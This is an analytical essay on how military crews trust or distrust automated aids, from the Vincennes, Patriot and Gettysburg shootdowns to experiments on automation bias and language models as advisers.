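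The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. One of its two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles in the combat information centre. The airport at Bandar Abbas also served the Iranian air force, which had just moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. After Iraq mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, revised rules allowed American captains to fire without waiting to be shot at.

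| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What people in the room did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | An aircraft over the runway at 900 feet | An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track from Iran. |
| 6.50 | About 6,200 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor reported a possible F-14. |
| 6.51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles, climbing | The air-defence officer told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. Another officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. |
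| 6.52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain held fire. |
| 6.53 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet, climbing | A petty officer began reporting a descent. The captain decided to fire. |
| 6.54 | 13,500 feet when the first missile hit | The captain turned the firing key five seconds into the minute. |

The mistaken identification began with a real signal. Aircraft answer a ship's radio query with codes. Civilian and military aircraft both use mode III, but only military aircraft use mode II. The airliner sent only mode III. But the identification supervisor also had a separate readout that showed replies from one chosen distance, which the supervisor had to adjust by hand as an aircraft moved. The supervisor left it set near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric layers were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground probably answered the query. The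 supervisor attributed its mode II code, which Iranian F-14s had been using, to the airliner.

The main Aegis computer attached every reply to a track, but it never attached a mode II reply to this one, nor did it identify the aircraft as an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. A crew member typed "F-14" on the large screens the captain was watching, so a person's conclusion appeared beside the computer's symbol.

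Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and the boats took up most of his attention. The large screens could not display altitude. His console had a small readout that did, but he normally left it to operators better trained to read it. He relied on the air-defence officer beside him, who relied on the petty officer calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The air-defence officer had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

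The captain had time to check whether the aircraft was descending. The reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, but reading one number takes a second or two. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick glance would have shown the aircraft climbing.

Headquarters had agreed that Rogers could engage at 20 miles after a warning, but he waited because his crew had detected no radar signals from a fighter. Some of the evidence that persuaded him to fire was weaker than it looked. The aircraft had not answered repeated warnings on two distress frequencies, one military and one civilian. The briefing for newly arrived ships said of the military frequency that "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". The investigators thought the airline pilot was probably too busy talking to controllers to monitor the civilian one. If an airliner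 was about as likely as a fighter to stay silent, the silence should barely have changed the odds that the aircraft was a fighter.

On an ordinary day, those odds would have favoured an airliner. The timetable listed six airline departures from Bandar Abbas that Sunday, counting each flight number once, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there during the previous week. The gun battle made a military flight more likely, since eleven F-4 fighters had taken off from the same airport during a clash in April. A sailor checked the timetable but found no matching flight, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018). Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, blames the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's departure 27 minutes behind schedule.

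### Those who thought it was an airliner

The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had seen the altitude rising and jumped up to tell Captain Rogers, who raised a hand in acknowledgement. Nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label. One objection from a crew that otherwise agrees can be strong evidence, as the earlier example of the deferential officer showed, but this one was only two words called out in a noisy room.

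Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and left a less experienced one in charge of the consoles where the reports originated. Crist concluded that this had removed a double check on those reports, although he thought Rogers could not have foreseen that. Headquarters could not check the reports either, because it had no usable live data from the Vincennes. It approved the engagement based on what the ship reported.

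The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the aircraft on its own radar. Its commander, David Carlson, had his crew aim a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, which would normally make a fighter pilot react, but the aircraft did not respond. It kept climbing and gave off no signals typical of an F-14. Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner but did not say so over the radio because he assumed the Aegis radar on the Vincennes gave better information than his own.

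The U.S. Department of Defense investigation records Carlson's narrower judgment that the aircraft was not a threat. He based this partly on how far from the Sides the aircraft would pass and on what an F-14 could do to a ship, which suggests that he had not entirely ruled out a fighter. Two of his sailors recalled recognising a scheduled airline flight and telling the officer who ran the ship's combat watch, who did not remember hearing it. The Vincennes had taken tactical control of the Sides about three minutes before it fired, so by objecting, Carlson would have contradicted the captain who now directed his ship.

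If Cox is right about Carlson's reasoning, Carlson's silence was the clearest deference to a machine in the incident, even though he could not see its display. He was right to trust the Vincennes's radar, which had tracked the same climb as his own, but he wrongly assumed that the ship's crew were reporting what it displayed. A single message comparing altitudes would have exposed the contradiction between their reports and the radar.

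### Rejected data or badly delivered data

Algorithm aversion is a poor description of what Rogers and his staff did on the Vincennes, although Kahn and colleagues treat the case as one of bias against automation. People can reject data only if they have seen it, and nothing in the testimony suggests that Rogers or his staff distrusted Aegis. Fogarty's conclusions give the bias explanation some support, because he wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone for information.

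Automation bias is not a much better explanation. The identification supervisor did rely on an automated cue without checking it against the main system, but after that the key officers relied on one another. If the crew had deferred completely to the Aegis altitude reading, they would have known that the aircraft was climbing.

Other explanations concern how the system presented its data. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider displaying altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the separate readout follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to separate vital information from the rest, so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays.

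The track numbers are the most disputed part of the story. The Vincennes first designated the airliner as track 4474. The Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the Vincennes's computer matched the two and kept 4131. About three minutes later, the British warship Manchester reported a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, at least 100 miles away, as track 4474. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the friendly aircraft.

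Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared a number on the data link at the same time, but one was still possible because one number had belonged to two aircraft in turn. The ship's records also contain two pieces of evidence for a mix-up. One operator selected number 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew remembered the contact flying at 445 or 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded about 385 before the missiles hit it. But the investigators could not recover what Rogers and the officers beside him had selected on their consoles, so there is no proof that anybody who influenced the decision was looking at the wrong aircraft.

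Fogarty preferred a Navy medical team's explanation that the petty officer, convinced that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also raised the possibility that the petty officer read out the falling range and listeners mistook it for altitude.

Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, reports that Rogers disputed the psychological account. He quoted the medical team as finding it "highly implausible" that five or more people at separate consoles would all misperceive the data in the same way. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data and sided with Rogers, though Dotterway had also interviewed him for the study.

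The five witnesses' accounts are weaker evidence than they seem because the petty officer was announcing the descent on a circuit that much of the room could hear. Crowe noted that the others may not have reached their conclusion independently. The track-number explanation is plausible but unproven, and more than one of these errors may have occurred.

The reviewing officers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one fact would have been decisive. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact that the crew assumed was hostile, closing at five or six miles a minute.

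### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews mistakenly shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22–23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification was based on how the aircraft was flying, and the criteria were broad enough to cover many kinds of missile, not just those Iraq might have had. The battery sent an identification query and got no valid answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

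The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider air picture that might have revealed a returning friendly jet. The inquiry also found that the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

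Kahn and colleagues use the Patriot as their example of a commission error. The term only partly fits the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew had very little information that could have contradicted the computer. By the standard that Jovchevski and colleagues apply to automation bias, most of the fault lies with those who set the criteria, designed the training and put the battery into action without its communications. The crew's only useful way to check the computer's label was to wait, which could have killed them if the label had been right.

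In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot batteries had engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, a ratio the board put at roughly 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

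For a crew that started from odds of 1 to 4,000, a "missile" label would raise the odds only to 1 to 4, even if the computer were 1,000 times as likely to give that label to a real missile as to a friendly aircraft. The real starting odds were better for most alarms, since few friendly flights approached a battery the way a missile would. Still, an alarm that a crew could safely obey during a missile barrage was much more likely to be false in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

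John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, put much of the blame on training. He argued that the Army had drilled crews in fixed routines, but that supervising an automated system requires the expertise to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

### The Gettysburg in 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people on the cruiser had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Air Force Times reports that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

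Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly. The Link 16 datalink had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening, coming back a little over two hours before the shots. The IFF query system displayed out-of-date replies and sometimes failed to match them with the ship's other tracking data, and the sailors on watch did not know it was faulty. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working properly.

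Other sources of information had failed too. The Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its equipment. Some of the cruiser's crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

The Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Its crew had not helped plan the strike on Yemen from which aircraft were returning. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern.

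The investigators concluded that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, along with too little training with the rest of the group. Forceful backup means that a subordinate who sees a mistake keeps objecting until someone deals with it, whereas the officer on the Vincennes who said "possible COMAIR" had objected once.

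The cruiser's crew could not easily have offered that backup, because many of them had the same faulty picture. People elsewhere in the strike group knew more. As the Gettysburg was firing, the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had called a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". Air Force Times reports that the officer running the group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to stop.

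The investigators held Hodges responsible, calling the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but wrote that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy had already relieved him of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had not properly assessed the combined risk of failing equipment and an inexperienced group. The Navy found the same IFF problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown.

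The officers of the Royal Majesty took a silent alarm to mean that their GPS was working. The crew of the Gettysburg seem to have made a similar mistake, taking the absence of a friendly marking as evidence about the aircraft when it was really evidence about their own equipment. If so, this was close to an omission error, except that the missing signal helped lead the crew to fire, whereas it led the Royal Majesty's officers to do nothing.

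### When an aircraft does not answer

In all three cases, an aircraft's failure to identify itself counted against it, although each time there was an innocent explanation.

The value of such silence as evidence depends heavily on whether the equipment works. Suppose friendly jets answer a working IFF query 98% of the time and enemy missiles never do. A missing reply then makes the odds that a contact is hostile 50 times higher (1 ÷ 0.02). A captain who starts at odds of 1 to 9 should move to about 5.6 to 1, a probability of 85%. That is high enough for a captain who requires odds of 4 to 1 before firing.

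If there is one chance in five that the ship's IFF has failed and displays no answers, a friendly jet will appear silent 21.6% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02). Silence then multiplies the odds that the jet is hostile by less than 5, raising them to only about 1 to 2, a probability of 34%, and the captain should hold fire. If the captain knows that the IFF has failed, silence is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 10%. The state of the equipment can therefore matter more than anything on the screen, and on the Gettysburg the people who needed to know about it were not told.

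Each crew needed a different remedy. The Vincennes crew needed to look at their system's data, the Patriot crew needed more reason to doubt their system, and the Gettysburg crew needed to know that their system was broken. An order to trust the machine more would have helped the Vincennes crew but made the Patriot crew's error more likely, and an order to trust it less would have had the opposite effects.

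A second opinion from outside the ship seems more generally useful. The Sides and the Truman's strike group both had information that the firing ship lacked or was not using. This information was a fully independent check because it came from other sensors or from other people who knew where the jets were. In both cases it existed before the second missile was launched, but nobody got it to the captain in a form that stopped him.

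### How investigations select and judge

All three cases came to light because people fired on friendly or civilian aircraft. In the month before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation reports nearly all of these challenges only as statistics. It describes one from 8 June because a British Airways flight obeyed a turn ordered by USS Halyburton and nearly collided with another airliner. The near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 is unusual because it became public even though officials caught the error in time.

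Selecting cases in this way can make an aid look worse than it is. Suppose crews follow an aid's advice to fire 990 times, and the advice is wrong in ten of them. Inquiries into those ten would each find a crew that had trusted a faulty machine, but none would examine the 980 cases in which crews were right to trust it. The inquiries therefore could not establish whether more scepticism would have saved lives or led to more deaths.

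Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators judge a decision. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he had received and used, and found that he had "acted in a prudent manner". The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges against "the totality of information available" to him and found the opposite. Both captains had fired on a harmless aircraft while correct information was available nearby. The verdicts differ partly because the investigators used different standards, though the cases also differ in other ways, including known equipment faults on Hodges's ship that he could have dealt with.

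Witnesses also give their accounts knowing the outcome. One supervisor on the Vincennes remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which seemed to confirm that it had been descending to attack. Investigators found from the tapes that the airliner had passed through that height as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

A tentative explanation can also come to be treated as fact. Roberts traces how this happened to the theory that stress had distorted the crew's perceptions. Fogarty wrote only that stress "may have played a major role". Three months after the shootdown, five psychologists who had read his report told Congress that failures of judgment under stress had clearly contributed. Congress then funded a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, and studies from that programme cited the Vincennes as an example of the problem. None of these steps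 added evidence about what the crew saw.

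## Whether military users trust AI too much or too little

Inquiries into shootdowns cannot show whether soldiers usually trust machines too much, so researchers have tested this in experiments, several with military personnel. The results conflict. In some experiments, people followed bad advice from an AI, while in others, soldiers trusted the AI less than a human officer or seemed to ignore it.

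### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The data come from 2022, before tools such as ChatGPT were in wide use.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

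Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners in many subjects overestimate how much they understand. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. Their model predicts that people with the lowest score would change their answer 20% of the time after advice from an AI. The predicted rate rises to 25% at middle scores and falls to 16% at the highest.

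The fall is less certain than the rise. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The model's coefficients imply that the 16% is a prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, about the highest score in the survey, the model predicts roughly 19%, close to the rate for people who knew least.

The curve also counts every change of answer, good or bad, so it does not measure over-reliance directly. The participants did not know that the advice was right only half the time and was therefore worthless. During practice, they had identified about 53% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing should accept the answers of any adviser that really is well tested, and so change about half of their own. Given what they knew, even the people at the peak of the curve may have relied too little on a well-tested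 AI.

There is some evidence that knowing more about AI helped. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI score increased.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

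When the AI gave wrong advice about one of the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. These figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The paper also reports the same mistakes as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, which gives lower rates of 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians.

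The cadets did better than the civilians even though wrong advice had more chances to mislead them. Wrong advice can lead people to abandon a right answer only if they had one to begin with, and the cadets had been right in 77% of practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians.

The cadets also changed their answer more often when they read that the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they read that it was still being tested (4.6%). The civilians' rates were almost the same in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group. The paper's overall switching rates are higher, at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, so the figures above must use a different base. They are useful for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how often people change their minds.

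Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given the description, but the cadets had based their trust on a claim about testing that they could not check, and both kinds of adviser were right half the time.

### Counting rejected advice

The paper reports algorithm aversion of 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians. The counts do not support the conclusion that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, although these percentages seem to suggest it.

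The cadets' 44.4% is 229 out of 516 rounds, and those 516 appear to be all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice was correct in about half of them, or about 258. If the cadets rejected correct advice 229 times, they rejected it almost 90% of the time they received it.

A more likely explanation is that the count includes rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed. A cadet who gave the right answer, saw the AI confirm it and changed nothing would then count as having rejected the advice. If the cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, right advice would have contradicted them in only about 60 rounds. The experiment is therefore useful evidence of how often cadets follow wrong advice, but very weak evidence of how often they refuse right advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust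 the AI.

The three years between the surveys also weaken the comparison. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap doesn't matter much because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater experience with AI reflects its spread since 2022, and Horowitz and Kahn's curve implies that such experience changes how people use advice. Civilian students surveyed in 2025 might therefore have behaved more like the cadets. Adjusting for AI background helps, but it cannot remove the effects of every change in those years.

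Another possible explanation is that the civilians made less effort. They scored close to chance in practice and hardly responded to the adviser's description, as one would expect if many were clicking through the survey without reading it closely. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and received a little course credit for finishing. The groups also differed in nationality, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. West Point's training may have made cadets less likely to follow wrong advice, but this comparison cannot establish that it did.

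### The case for aversion

Legal scholars and ethicists often assume that officers will approve whatever an AI recommends. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that this assumption lacks evidence from military targeting and ignores research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes as an example, but the crew's testimony gives that view little support.

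Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which describes two experiments using a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information.

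This is evidence of a double standard. Suppose an officer will approve a strike based on a human analyst's report if the odds that the target is genuine are at least 4 to 1, but requires at least 8 to 1 when the report comes from an equally reliable AI. At 6 to 1, the officer approves the analyst's target and rejects the AI's, although the evidence is equally strong. An officer with good reason to think the AI less reliable would not be showing aversion, since the AI's report would then be weaker evidence.

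The researchers found no sign of automation bias, but soldiers who prefer human advice may still fail to check the AI's advice properly. Suppose that only 40% of proposed strikes deserve approval, whether they come from human officers or the AI, and that soldiers approve 70% of the officers' proposals and 60% of the AI's. They would trust the AI less than the officers but still approve too many of its strikes.

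Soldiers may have used the extra detail to judge the target for themselves, or it may simply have made the AI more persuasive. The abstract supports the first interpretation, because it reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. Kahn and colleagues caution that overly simple or demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust.

Reports from Gaza that analysts approved Lavender's targets in seconds seem to contradict the Israeli experiments. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong. They attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, commanders made the important decision about how far to trust the system before any analyst saw a target.

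Commanders also need to know that information came from a machine before they can discount it for that reason. Participants in the experiments knew whether an officer or an AI had supplied their information, but the NZ Herald reported that documents for senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived.

Even real aversion to AI might not reduce the number of strikes. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80% of the analysts' targets and only 60% of the AI's, they would approve 10,950 strikes a year instead of 80. Shereshevsky presents this concern as theory. Armed forces might not have enough weapons or aircraft to strike so many targets.

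### Labels that made no clear difference

An Australian experiment is the best evidence that soldiers may pay little attention to an aid. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached or walked past a friendly soldier. They were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

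Some clips had labels like those an image-recognition AI would add, and the labels were wrong on half of those clips. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they blurred it for the last 27 trainees. Overall accuracy fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

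The trainees could have used help identifying one of the cameras, which Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* as unusually shaped. Their model estimates that when a person in military clothing held it in the clear footage, trainees made the right decision only about a third of the time and fired the other two-thirds. The estimate was about the same whether the label was right or wrong. This result points against the paper's suggestion that the trainees hesitated to shoot.

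The labels may have had so little effect because the briefing warned the trainees that some could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people trust what they see for themselves more than information from an unfamiliar machine. Half of the labels were wrong, so it was reasonable to ignore them, and the result is weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

The study is also weak evidence that labels have no effect. In one of the blurred scenes, the estimated share of right decisions was 87% with a wrong label and about 70% with no label. That difference could be due to chance, but a study of only 27 trainees was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

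### A false alarm and a simulated launch

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon afterwards four more. Petrov's job was to pass on warnings, and his superiors would have had only minutes to decide how to respond. He reasoned that a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

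Petrov judged the warning by asking what else he would expect to see if it were true. But we can't tell from one famous success how often other people would do the same.

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* tested 113 people in a similar situation, using an AI instead of a satellite system. Most had no relevant expertise. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack and decide whether to strike first. Some participants also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked.

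In the fifth crisis the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

| What participants had experienced | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| An AI that had seemed reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| An AI that had raised one clearly unreasonable alarm | 9.1% |

Among the 113 participants, these percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. The difference between the first two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain.

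Across the five crises, participants tended to launch once they thought an attack was more than about 61% likely. Anyone who accepted the AI's figure of 67% would have crossed that threshold. But the AI used only the 25 indicators that participants could read themselves, so its assessment added no new evidence. Its good record was also short. Coin tosses would correctly predict whether North Korea would attack four times in a row about one time in 16.

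No group received advice from a person, so Tao acknowledges that participants might have followed a human analyst just as readily. Their task also differed from Petrov's, because they decided whether to launch weapons and he decided what to report. He knew the warning system and had a professional's idea of what an attack should look like, which most participants lacked.

### Why the results differ

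Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What participants could judge for themselves | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Right or wrong advice, from an AI or a person | An aircraft with some features hidden | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Whether target information came from an AI or human officers | The information about the target | Soldiers approved more strikes on human information until they had more detail |
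| Dobos and colleagues | Right labels, wrong labels or none | Video of the person and the object | Labels had no significant effect |
| Tao | A reliable AI, an AI that had failed once, or no AI | 25 warning indicators | A reliable AI more than tripled the share who launched |

Tao compared AI advice with no advice, while Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross compared it with human advice, so both studies could be right about the same people. Suppose 10% of soldiers would approve a doubtful strike without advice, 30% would approve it on an AI's advice and 40% on an officer's. A researcher who compared the first two rates would report automation bias, and one who compared the last two would report algorithm aversion.

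The participants' own evidence also differed. The Australian trainees could see the stranger on the screen. Tao's participants had to weigh 25 indicators in less than two minutes, so the AI's single figure saved them far more work. Experience with the aid probably mattered too. The trainees heard at the start that the labels could be wrong, and one bad alarm brought Tao's participants back to about the launch rate of people without an AI.

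High stakes alone do not explain the pattern. The Israeli personnel became more cautious about the AI's advice when more civilians might die, but Tao's participants were more willing to start a nuclear war when the AI recommended it. The Israelis were military personnel making a kind of decision they or their colleagues might really face. They were also judging a proposal to attack, so refusing it would spare civilians, whereas Tao's participants were judging a warning, and ignoring a true one could mean suffering a nuclear attack.

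Concern about blame could make people trust AI more or less. Dobos and colleagues describe a theory called "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because it lets them feel less responsible if something goes wrong. But an officer might feel better protected from blame by a human colleague's judgment than by an AI's, especially if civilians die. That would fit the Israeli results, but nobody has shown that it caused them.

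Rank and experience may also matter, but the evidence on senior officers mostly concerns their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. This suggests that officers do not trust or distrust AI indiscriminately, but a survey of attitudes cannot show whether they would follow wrong advice under pressure.

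### Conditions that nobody reproduced

Some of the experiments resembled particular features of command. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, similar to the 9 to 20 seconds that the Carney's crew had for a ballistic missile. The Israeli experiments had the most realistic participants and equipment, because military personnel worked with a replica of a system in use. The Australian trainees had to choose when to fire while the scene was still unfolding.

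No lives were at stake in any of these experiments. The University of Haifa describes the Israeli project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, as an experimental survey with simulated decisions. The West Point cadets received the same credit whether their answers were right or wrong. People might check advice more carefully if a mistake could kill someone, or they might check it less because they were frightened, tired or under attack. These experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

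The experiments also could not reproduce months of work with an aid that is nearly always right. Tao's participants saw only four earlier assessments, and half of the advice in the aircraft and Australian experiments was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for commanders, the experiments may understate how much commanders would come to rely on a good aid.

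None of the researchers tested isolation by comparing people who could reach an independent colleague or a superior with people who could not. Sitting alone at a computer is different from commanding a ship whose crew all see the same wrong label. The evidence for aversion also comes from situations that an isolated commander may not share. The Australian trainees could watch the target themselves, whereas a captain usually sees only a track on a display. The Israelis preferred information from human officers, but a captain who has lost contact with headquarters may have no human analyst to turn to. These differences are a reason to worry more about over-reliance at sea than the Israeli and Australian results alone would suggest. This is still an inference, because the experiment that found the clearest over-reliance mostly tested people with no relevant expertise.

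## Language models as advisers and report writers

Most of the aids described so far display a label, a number or a route. A large language model, which is trained on enormous amounts of text, answers in prose. Its answers include reasons, an officer can argue with it, and its answers depend partly on how the officer phrases the question. It can also turn an answer into a formal report that looks like any other.

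The US military already uses language models widely. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform based on a government version of Google's Gemini, and in August 2026 it added Grok. *AI hallucination of Chinese nuclear components almost led to US military attack* (Orland, 2026) reports that a Pentagon representative told Congress in June that 1.5 million personnel had used the military's generative AI tools. The representative also boasted of using them to help write reports for Congress, a very different task from commanding a ship.

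Researchers have mostly studied language models with members of the public who asked about trivia, politics or their private lives, so applying the results to commanders takes some inference.

### Explanations that hide a guess

An officer who knows a colleague well can often hear when that colleague is guessing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can detect a model's uncertainty from its prose. Across two rounds of experiments, 301 Americans each read 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability that the model computes but users normally never see.

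The score for either one is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78% | 59% |

The system therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it never reached the reader. A fluent paragraph may not contain even a sign like the letters "DR", which the GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty displayed when it lost its signal.

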